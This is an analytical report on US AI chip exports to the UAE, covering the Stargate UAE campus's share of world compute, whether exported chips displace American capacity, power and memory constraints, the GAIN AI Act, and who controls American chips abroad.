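After three full years, the UAE would have received 3.75 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2028 if that stock grows quickly, and about 2% if it grows slowly. G42's fifth of those chips would be less than half a percent of the world's stock in either case.

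If the quota moved to newer Nvidia chips as they came out, as Tom's Hardware reported, its share of world compute would shrink more slowly. World compute grows both because buyers install more chips and because newer chips are faster. If the quota counts chips of the latest generation, its share falls only as the number of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65%. Over that quarter, a fixed number of the newest chips would have lost about 40% of its share of those shipments, and a fixed amount of compute would have lost half.

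Bloomberg's estimate for G42 implied that each chip under the deal would have the computing power of up to 5 H100s. At 5 H100s per chip, the full quota would provide 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or between 1.2% and 3.4% of that year's additions. So newer chips slow the decline but probably don't stop it.

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in that quarter, each about as powerful as a GB300. By comparison, the UAE's quota is 500,000 chips a year.

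The UAE's chip quota may matter less than it did in 2025. According to EnterpriseAM, a US rule of July 2026 lets G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027, and gives eight American companies licence-free status for their data centres in the UAE. Buildings and electricity could now limit the UAE's compute before the quota does.

### The same comparison in gigawatts

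Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect AI chips to wear out or become obsolete after only three to five years. The buildings and power supply last much longer, so an owner can keep refilling a site with better hardware. This makes an H100-equivalent figure for a future campus hard to interpret. Heim's figure of 2.5 million B200s is what the campus would hold if it had been filled in 2025.

Epoch's projections for Stargate UAE show how quickly such a figure goes out of date. The first 200 MW, due in December 2026, would provide about 1,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The next 800 MW, which Epoch expects by January 2028, would provide about 2,210 per megawatt, or 75% more. At the later rate, the full 5 GW would hold about 11 million H100-equivalents instead of 6.25 million. But American data centres will also install the newer chips, so the UAE's share of the world total would not rise by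 75%.

Comparing gigawatts avoids this problem as long as both countries use equally efficient chips, as the UAE and the United States do. The world had about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026, according to Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's future in AI. Five gigawatts would have been 17% of that, but would be 1.4% of the roughly 370 GW the project expects by 2031.

The campus would be a much bigger change for the UAE than for the world. At full load, it would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first gigawatt would need almost three times as much as all the country's existing data centres. State companies are building a 1 GW gas plant to supply data centres and a solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock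 from 2027. Even if data centres got all of that power, it would meet only two-fifths of the campus's demand.

### A small share and a very large site

National shares are of little use for judging whether the best training facility in the world could end up in Abu Dhabi, as some fear. That depends on how much compute the UAE puts in one place and on what other companies build.

In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested that a Gulf company that acquired more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would be on track to build data centres as large as those of the leading developers. They suggested that more than a million chips by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. At the time, the largest AI data centre had around 200,000 H100s.

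American companies have since built much larger sites. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Prometheus site reached 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and Epoch expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to pass a million in July. The second threshold is therefore out of date, like the quota, because a cluster of a million H100-equivalents would no longer be the largest in 2027.

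On Epoch's median estimate, Stargate UAE will have 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. It would be smaller than Meta's Hyperion (3.7 million) and a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa (3.5 million), and about the same size as a Google site called Goodnight. The UAE could therefore have a site more than half the size of the largest, but by the supply estimates above, 2 million would be only about 1.5% to 2% of the world's stock.

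How much can a developer do with one such site? The largest known training run as of mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. Suppose that training achieves 40% of the peak, an assumption on the optimistic side:

- The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, would perform about 2 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second and finish the run in about a month.
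- G42's approved 35,000 GB300s, on a single network, would perform about 7 × 10¹⁹ a second and finish it in about 12 weeks.

The times would roughly double with 16-bit numbers. In either case, the chips covered by an approval for 0.3% of the world's compute would be enough to repeat the largest known training run within six months.

Being able to repeat Grok 4's training run is less alarming than it sounds, because leading the field is much harder. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers don't disclose the size of every run, so some may have been larger. They also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years posed a manageable risk to American leadership, which still seems reasonable.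 But national shares are a poor test of whether a country has enough chips to train a powerful model.

The Trump administration official who expected the UAE to have the most powerful training facility of 2029 was presumably thinking of the whole 5 GW campus. With 2028 chips, the campus would exceed any site in Epoch's projections for that year. But G42 and its partners would have to finish it within about three years and connect the chips as one cluster for the prediction to come true.

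Both are now doubtful. In May 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* questioned whether the campus would hold a single cluster, since companies might worry about espionage and US officials might not want one national project to control all the chips. War has since given the UAE its own reason to spread the chips out.

### What has been built

In December 2025, G42 expected to complete the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). The quarter ended without an announcement that the site was running, and in mid-November Epoch still listed its capacity as zero.

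Construction has advanced. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that the first advanced chips had arrived in the country and that the 200 MW would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In August an executive of Khazna, G42's data-centre company, told Khaleej Times that builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment inside, and that Khazna still planned to hand over capacity to customers in 2026 (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In October El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the phase as almost finished.

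In June, officials promised more capacity than this, saying that a first phase of 500 MW would open by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Neither Khazna's account nor Epoch's supports the higher figure.

Epoch's own date for the 200 MW, December 2026, is a projection from a November 2025 satellite image that showed two partly built structures and no clear sign of others. Epoch compared them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. Epoch's optimistic date for the full gigawatt is the third quarter of 2027, which would require eight more buildings to have started together in December 2025. It considers staggered construction more realistic.

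The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iranian strikes damaged two of Amazon's UAE data centres in March, and a month later Iran's military identified Stargate as a target in a video. Khazna said the war had not delayed its deliveries. But The National cites a Reuters report from September that the UAE was turning the 5 GW plan into a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities, air defences, and duplicate power and cooling. Each additional site needs its own grid connection and backup generators. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so the new plan would make the compute less useful for training even if the total stayed at 5 GW.

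Planned capacity also far exceeds built capacity in the rest of the region. EnterpriseAM, citing data from the property firm JLL, puts Middle Eastern data-centre capacity at roughly 1 GW in operation, 2.2 GW under construction and 12 GW in planning, so nearly four-fifths of the total is only planned. These figures appear to cover data centres of every kind, so the region's AI capacity is even smaller.

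### The Gulf beside other large projects

The Gulf is competing with many other places for large data centres, and some of those places already have more compute running. We can compare them directly using Epoch's site data. The projections date from June 2026, except those for Stargate UAE, which Epoch updated in November.

| Site | Country | H100-equivalents, latest observation by mid-2026 | Projection |
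|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | United States | 760,000 | 1 million, October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | United States | 560,000 | 1.1 million, July 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 510,000 | 1 million, November 2026 |
| Meta Hyperion | United States | 0 | 3.7 million, January 2028 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 280,000 | 490,000, October 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 130,000 | none listed |
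| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 84,000 | none listed |
| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | 32,000 | 470,000, September 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | UAE | 0 | 253,000, December 2026; 2 million, January 2028 |

The Malaysian site had more compute in April 2026 than Stargate UAE is due to have at the end of the year, though the Gulf deals have had far more attention. The American sites are also growing faster. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had no working compute in June 2025, when land clearing began in Abu Dhabi. Eleven months later it had more than half a million H100-equivalents. Abilene was much further along in June 2025, but its growth still shows how much the American total can rise while a foreign project is under construction.

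Among the longer-term plans on Europe 2031's list, the UAE's 5 GW campus is the largest single project outside the United States. India has announced three projects, of 3, 1 and 1 GW, which also total 5 GW. South Korea has 4 GW in two projects, Canada 3.6 GW, Saudi Arabia 3.5 GW and Brazil 2.5 GW. The UAE and Saudi Arabia together account for 8.5 GW, a little over a third of the almost 24 GW planned across these six countries.

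Europe could have far more compute than the UAE even without a site as large as the Abu Dhabi campus. Europe 2031 projects almost 21 GW across the continent by 2031, four times the campus's capacity, with 37% of it, or nearly 8 GW, in France. When the Gulf deals were announced, one of the largest European plans was a 1.4 GW data centre in France, and Just Security cited the Abu Dhabi campus as evidence of Europe's failure to build on the same scale. That is a fair comparison of individual sites, but it doesn't measure total capacity.

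### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

The Europe 2031 forecast gives regional shares of AI capacity in 2031, measured in gigawatts:

| Region | Share in 2031 | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | 255 GW |
| China | 15% | 55 GW |
| Europe | 5% | 20 GW |
| All other countries, including the Gulf states | 11% | 40 GW |

The forecast of the world total assumes that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. The forecasters expect supply-chain shortages to cause the slowdown, above all a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. For Europe, they added up existing and announced data centres and assumed that companies would build most of the announced ones. China's figure comes from unpublished work by another forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The American share is what remains, so any error in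 the other three figures changes it directly.

The forecast is in gigawatts, while today's 72% counts H100-equivalents. China's share is larger in gigawatts, so the gap between the two figures shouldn't be read as a fall in the US share. The forecast is better evidence that the United States would keep a large majority even if other countries built a lot. Its 40 GW for all other countries is already generous, since the gigawatt-scale projects on the list add up to only 24 GW. The remaining 16 GW would have to come from smaller data centres and unannounced projects.

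In this forecast, the 8.5 GW of Emirati and Saudi projects would be 2.3% of the world total. They could lower the American share by at most 2.3 percentage points, and only if every chip would otherwise have gone to the United States. If everything in JLL's Middle Eastern pipeline were built and used entirely for AI, the region would have about 4% of the world total.

In May 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the Middle East would have more than 6 GW of data-centre capacity in operation by 2030, and possibly considerably more. The region now has about 1 GW. Finishing everything under construction would bring it to 3.2 GW, so reaching 6 GW would also require about a quarter of the 12 GW in planning to open by 2030. That is possible but far from certain, because the forecast predates the war. At 6 GW, the region would have about 2% of the roughly 300 GW that Europe 2031's growth rates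 imply for 2030.

Humain's ambitions look harder to reach. The Saudi company has spoken of handling 7% of the world's AI workloads, and 7% of a world capacity of 300 GW would be 21 GW. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* reports that Humain is aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030, about 0.6% of that capacity, and for more in the longer term. Even the 6.6 GW that Chavez reported would be only 2.2%.

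Adding up announced projects can easily produce larger shares, as it did in TRG Datacenters' ranking. Federal Reserve staff used Epoch's data to chart planned AI clusters to 2030, but they had to leave out China for lack of information and counted undated projects in the 2030 total. Their chart therefore can't be used to forecast shares either.

In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Josh You doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, even without the war. The Gulf states produce about 2% of the world's economic output and have far less electricity, land and labour than the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia. The article also cites research suggesting that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States, which conflicts with The National's description of the UAE's power as low-cost. Josh You thinks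 companies may plan data centres in the Gulf partly to win over its investors.

You's 10% is a rough ceiling, not a prediction. In a world of 370 GW, it would require 37 GW, more than twice everything now operating, under construction or planned in the Middle East. The region's existing and planned capacity could reach 10% only if the rest of the world built far less than expected, leaving the global total at about 150 GW.

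## Would the exported chips otherwise have been installed in the United States?

Most exported chips would probably otherwise be installed in the United States, at least until the shortage of memory for AI chips eases. American companies buy nearly all the AI chips they can get, and the United States received 78% of the world's new compute in the first half of 2026. But some American buyers now struggle to find electricity for their chips, and exporting a chip that would otherwise have sat in a warehouse doesn't reduce American computing capacity.

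The answer depends on which data center input is scarcest. If chips are scarcest, each one exported means one fewer installed in the United States. If the scarcest input is electricity, permits or money, a partner country with plenty of it can install additional chips, so exports increase the number installed worldwide.

### A simple model

The following model is this text's own simplification:

change in American compute = exports × (matching − displacement)

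Displacement is the fraction of exported chips that American data centres would otherwise have installed. Matching is the extra American capacity the importing country pays for, per unit of compute it imports. Suppose the UAE imports 100 chips, 60 of which would have gone to American data centres, and pays for 20 chips' worth of American capacity that nobody else would have built. American capacity changes by 100 × (0.2 − 0.6), a loss of 40 chips.

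The table applies the model to one year of the full UAE quota, 1.25 million H100-equivalents. It also shows how the American share of a world stock of 30 million, initially 72%, would change if all the chips arrived at once. It assumes that, without the exports, manufacturers would not have made the chips that displace no others.

| Displacement | Change in American compute, no matching | American share | Change with full matching | American share |
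|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −1.25 million | 67.8% | 0 | 69.1% |
| Half | −0.63 million | 68.5% | +0.63 million | 69.7% |
| None | 0 | 69.1% | +1.25 million | 70.3% |

The American share falls in every case, even when American compute grows. With full matching and no displacement, half of the additional compute is in the United States, which is less than the initial American share of 72%. The UAE would have to fund about 2.6 units of compute in the United States for every unit at home to keep the American share at 72%.

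Matching and displacement are linked, although the table treats them as independent. A UAE-funded data centre in Texas also needs chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, it takes them from other American buyers, and matching adds no compute. If American electricity is scarce, it takes a grid connection that another company wanted. Matching adds compute mainly when money is scarce, or when the money pays for new power plants or chip component factories.

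### Chips and memory

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in May 2025 that the supply of advanced American chips was essentially fixed and that the big technology companies could afford to buy all of it indefinitely. If both assumptions hold, almost every exported chip would otherwise have been installed in the United States. Mowshowitz accepted that Gulf money and electricity would matter much more if the assumptions were wrong. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same case to supporters of export limits in Congress. He argued that every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*).

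The evidence on components mostly supports them for now. Besides its processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's supply of each component goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

- Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four companies used nearly all the capacity of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to between 80% and 85%.
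- Memory has been the main bottleneck since 2025. The four companies took nearly all of the supply in the second half of that year, and all three large suppliers have effectively sold out. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.
- Processors were less of a constraint. The four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers, so they could outbid makers of phones and computers for more. Epoch expects this to get harder as new AI chips move to a more advanced manufacturing process.

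American demand has absorbed extra memory quickly. China was a major buyer of this memory until US export controls cut it off at the end of 2024. The four American companies were increasing their orders at the time, and supplies were short again within months.

Supply can still grow over a longer period, however. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the memory suppliers. A Gulf order for delivery in 2027 mostly competes for output that suppliers have already planned, but an order for 2030 could help pay for additional production.

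Patel and colleagues argued that Western buyers stood to gain from chip exports to the Gulf, in response to the fear that these would drain chips from American developers. They said American firms would get chips and money from the Gulf, and they also thought American power grids were reaching their physical limits.

Part of this disagreement is about which compute to count. Patel and colleagues focus on the compute that American companies can use, wherever it is, whereas displacement concerns compute in the United States. Only their argument about the grid bears on displacement, because it implies that American data centres could not have used the chips.

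### Power and permits

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called power the company's biggest problem and warned that it could end up with chips it cannot plug in. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, collects evidence that the problem is widespread.

New power plants take years to connect to the American grid. In 2024, projects of more than 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, and then took another 35 months to start operating. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission, take more than two years to be delivered, and sometimes five. A data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and up to three in California, but one to three years is more typical nationally.

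Many developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. Buying the equipment takes one or two years. This is also getting harder, because GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Political opposition is growing too, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres.

But the United States generated about 4,300 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 490 GW, so a 5 GW campus running at full power would need only about 1% of that. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* lists seven American sites for OpenAI with more than 9 GW of planned capacity, nearly twice that of the Abu Dhabi campus. Four of the sites use or plan to use on-site power. Only the site in Abilene had working capacity when Epoch compiled the list, and most of the others should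 be finished at the end of 2028.

American companies can usually find power for data centers at home if they are willing to wait. Whether they build abroad instead depends on how long the wait is and how much it costs them.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to estimate this cost. It covers a hypothetical 100 MW data centre with Nvidia GB200 chips over 12 years in each of ten countries. It estimates the revenue from the chips, subtracts the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, and gives less weight to later income. The model values the American data centre at about $10 billion, and opening a year late reduces that by $543 million.

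At full capacity, the data centre would earn almost $200 million a month. The loss from a year's delay is much smaller than a year's revenue because the owner still gets most of the money, only later. The model leaves out that AI developers also fall behind their competitors while they wait.

| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
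| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

A company should therefore be willing to pay double the American price for electricity if it can open a year earlier. Cheap energy is a weak reason to build in the Gulf, and speed would be a better one. In the model, the time from project approval to first operation is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first of the ten countries, and a data centre there is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States.

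A two-month advantage is too small to suggest that chips bound for Abu Dhabi would have sat idle in the United States. Actual construction times don't suggest this either. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months, while Stargate UAE is due to take about as long to open its first 200 MW.

The 3.5% figure also excludes the effects of the war with Iran. If the war delays construction by six months and raises the cost of insurance and materials, the UAE would be 1.7% behind the United States in the model. A longer war that delays construction by a year would leave it 7.8% behind and in sixth place.

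The American figure of 24 months may be too low for two reasons. It assumes a state that welcomes data centres, such as Texas, and leaves out the time needed to find a site and get early permits. It also describes a typical project, but whether the exported chips would otherwise have been installed in the United States depends on how quickly the country could build additional data centres. Each additional one competes for the same turbines, transformers and electricians, so it could take much longer. With another year of delay, the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and American data centres could have used fewer of the exported chips in time.

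Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the United States cannot build all the AI infrastructure it needs at home. They would put much of the rest in allied democracies rather than the Gulf, which is exposed to attack and whose six monarchies together generate less than a fifth as much electricity as the United States. Their model gives some support to this, because sites in Finland and Canada would also do better than an American site that was a year late. Neither country is within range of Iranian missiles.

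### Money, and an estimate of displacement

Gulf investment would add to American compute if American companies could not afford the chips themselves. Patel and colleagues made this case in May 2025, arguing that AI projects had become too large even for the hyperscalers to finance alone, and that smaller cloud companies were vulnerable to any rise in interest rates. They thought Gulf funds could lend more cheaply and take more risks.

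Spending since then has weakened the argument as it applies to the largest companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or 2% of US economic output. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, less than 6% of that. Smaller cloud companies may still need the money, but while memory is sold out, lending to them mostly changes which American company gets the chips.

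If the Gulf's chips had gone to other buyers in the same proportions as new compute in the first half of 2026, about 78% would have gone to the United States, a displacement of roughly 0.8. The true figure is probably lower, because some American buyers lack the power to run more chips and Gulf orders may encourage a little extra production. A range of 0.5 to 0.8 seems reasonable for chips delivered through 2027, with lower displacement after that if the memory shortage ends.

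If 80% of the exported chips would otherwise have been installed in the United States and there is no matching, one year of the full UAE quota would leave the United States with about 1 million fewer H100-equivalents. That is about 4% of the roughly 26 million it would otherwise add in 2026. With new compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the loss would set the United States back about two weeks.

### The UAE's promise to build in the United States

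The agreement of May 2025 was supposed to prevent even this loss. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". If none of those American data centres would have been built otherwise, matching would be 1 and American compute could not fall.

As worded, the condition could be met with much less than that. For example, the UAE could lend money for a data centre that an American company was going to build anyway. The fact sheet does not specify a deadline or who will measure the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* described the condition differently, as a dollar invested in American infrastructure for each dollar that the UAE spends at home. A dollar buys different amounts of compute in different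 places and years, so matching the spending would not necessarily match the capacity.

It is also unclear how much of the money is new. The White House presents the data centres as part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment plan that the UAE announced in March 2025, two months before the chip agreement. That plan would require $140 billion a year, while the UAE's direct investments in the United States totalled $35 billion in 2023. The Emirati ambassador put past investment at $1 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). That figure probably includes shares and bonds, which do not count as direct investment, and buying existing shares in American companies does not pay for data centres.

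Matching the whole 5 GW campus would cost about $190 billion if each gigawatt cost as much as Epoch's figure for the first. The UAE could pay for that out of its $1.4 trillion plan, if it carried the plan out.

The clearest example of Emirati capacity in the United States is in Barker, New York. Epoch AI's *Core42 Lake Mariner* estimates that G42's subsidiary Core42 has 72,000 H100-equivalents running there on 58 MW, at a cost of $2.2 billion. Core42 rents the buildings from the American company TeraWulf, according to RTTNews' *TeraWulf Announces Long-term Data Center Lease Agreements With Core42*. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) adds that Core42 signed a 20 MW lease in Minneapolis in May 2026 and secured $550 million from the British bank HSBC in June to help finance its expansion.

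Lake Mariner is weak evidence that the promise is working. Builders began clearing land there in October 2024, seven months before the UAE made the promise. In May 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the site to grow from 70 MW to more than 200 MW in 2026, but Epoch now projects no growth beyond 58 MW. The site's operator, TeraWulf, might also have found another tenant anyway, since the cloud company Fluidstack reportedly plans to install Google's chips on the same campus.

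Lake Mariner is also much smaller than the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which should provide 253,000 H100-equivalents. If all of Lake Mariner counted as new American capacity, matching for that phase would be about 0.28, and with displacement at 0.8, the United States would still lose about 130,000 H100-equivalents. If Lake Mariner would have been built or rented out anyway, the loss would be about 200,000.

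The UAE also invests in American AI companies through its fund MGX, which has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Some of that money pays for compute. But Anthropic and OpenAI have many other investors, so their data centres probably don't depend on Emirati money.

The Trump administration has considered extending the idea to other countries. A draft rule that Tom's Hardware described in March 2026 would require foreign buyers of 200,000 or more GB300-class chips to invest in American AI data centres. Such a requirement would increase American compute most if it covered new power plants as well as buildings, because buildings without electricity do not relieve the shortage.

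### First refusal for American buyers

Some members of Congress have tried to limit exports that would take chips from American buyers. In 2025, the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them. According to Mondaq, exporters would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and that the export would not create one. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* adds that exporters could not have offered foreign customers better prices than American customers.

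The GAIN AI Act would give American companies first claim on chips meant for export. In principle, this is a good test of displacement, because the chips would be exported only if no American company had a use for them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that foreign buyers would be reluctant to negotiate a deal that an American company could take over at the last minute, and that this would lower the value of American chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would revive parts of the diffusion rule and cover even older chips.

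The bill probably would not have affected the Gulf deals much. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2025 that it covered exports to allies, but MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* described the version that the Senate passed in October as applying to "countries of concern", such as China. Even if the bill had covered the UAE, its right of first refusal for American buyers would not have stopped them from installing their chips in Abu Dhabi, and American companies are due to receive four-fifths of the UAE's quota.

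The GAIN AI Act did not become law. The Senate attached it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version after Nvidia and the White House opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) and Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). A January 2026 rule applies a weaker form of the idea to sales of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China, tying the permitted exports to sales in the United States.

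On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, endorsed the principle, telling the Senate Banking Committee that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Banks asked why Nvidia had lobbied against the bill if Huang believed that, and Huang replied that he did not know its details (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*). Congressional leaders have agreed to put three other chip bills into this year's defence package, including Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act. In describing these bills, Eastland mentions limits on sales to China and location tracking for exported chips, but no right of first refusal.

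## Who controls American chips in another country, and could that control be lost?

The United States has firm control over future chip deliveries to the Gulf but weaker control over chips already there. American companies may own and run the machines, but the host government controls the land, the electricity and the police. Neither could fully protect the sites in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon has not been able to recover all the data stored there.

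### Five kinds of control

A government or company can control a data centre in at least five ways. No single party controls the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in all five.

| Kind of control | What it allows | Who has it in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Policing the site, cutting its power, seizing equipment | The UAE government |
| Ownership | Selling, moving or replacing the chips | American companies for four-fifths of the reported quota, G42 for the rest |
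| Operation | Running the machines, admitting customers and monitoring them | G42, with American partners such as Oracle |
| Use | Choosing what the chips work on | OpenAI and other approved tenants, and their customers |
| Supply | Providing or withholding new chips, parts and software | Nvidia and other American suppliers, under US export rules |

Some of these entries are uncertain. For example, it is unclear who owns the chips in the first 200 MW. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring that capacity online, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Two months earlier, the United States had approved chip sales to G42 itself, so G42 may own some of them. But the approved chips would use only about 70 MW, so the rest must belong to other buyers or be covered by later approvals.

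Who will operate the campus is less clear than Lutnick's promise suggested, because G42 will run it alongside the American companies. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. An operator could use that access to report a customer's misuse to a government, or to help steal a model.

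Control over how chips are used can be further split between whoever operates them and whoever supplies the AI models. Abu Dhabi's government has begun using OpenAI's models to check permit applications against its regulations, starting with food imports. According to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, the models run on chips in the UAE through OpenAI's local inference service, and officials make the final decisions. OpenAI could withdraw its models, but whoever operated the chips could then install an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and continue the work.

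OpenAI's use of the campus is not settled either. It was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, but more than a year after the announcement it had still not signed a lease, according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. OpenAI said that month that it was making good progress on the infrastructure.

### American operators outside the United States

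The operator's nationality matters because governments can claim legal authority over their own companies abroad and over anything on their own territory. Both the UAE and the United States could therefore give Microsoft orders about a data centre it runs in Abu Dhabi. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the world's computing infrastructure is open to such competing claims in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*

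The researchers searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. The projects include supercomputers and cloud facilities, some only planned, with a combined investment of $360 billion. They used an AI search tool to find sources, then checked the data by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware.

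Few projects had published the number of their chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
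| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects but account for about 75% of the investment in projects whose operator is known. The Chinese figures are probably too low because there is little public information about projects in China.

The study assesses a country's sovereignty over its data centres by who operates them, and it gives no separate figure for American ownership. Its closest figure counts projects involving American companies in any role, including owner, operator, funder and hardware supplier. Those projects accounted for 68% of all the investment and 93% of the AI investment. A project counts even if an American company only sold it the chips, so the 93% does not measure ownership.

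The United States controls the supply of chips to more AI projects than American operators run. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American designs. Richardson and colleagues therefore rank export controls as Washington's strongest means of influencing AI development abroad, followed by its authority over American operators. They also warn that export controls will weaken if other countries find substitutes for American technology.

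By one estimate, the United States could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. That figure is the sum of the 54% located in the United States and 48% of the rest. However, the 54% comes from a market estimate for large data centres of all kinds, and the American share of AI compute is higher. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 10% is in China, and American companies operate 56% of the rest, the United States could claim authority over about 82% of AI compute.

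Both totals are rough. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals, and more than a third of the investment has no known operator. Their standard search question included the term "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured government-backed schemes over the private data centres that American companies tend to build. If so, the study understates the American role.

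A government's legal claim over a company also doesn't guarantee that the company will obey. If Washington orders an American operator to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi and the UAE orders it to continue service, the result depends on what each government can do to the company and its staff. Richardson and colleagues expect that governments will have to negotiate over such conflicts.

### The rule of July 2026

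The clearest statement of American control over supply to the UAE is a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. Export regulations sort countries into groups that affect which goods need a licence. BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and into A:5, a group of close partners. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) presents the change as recognition of the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, including its support during the war with Iran.

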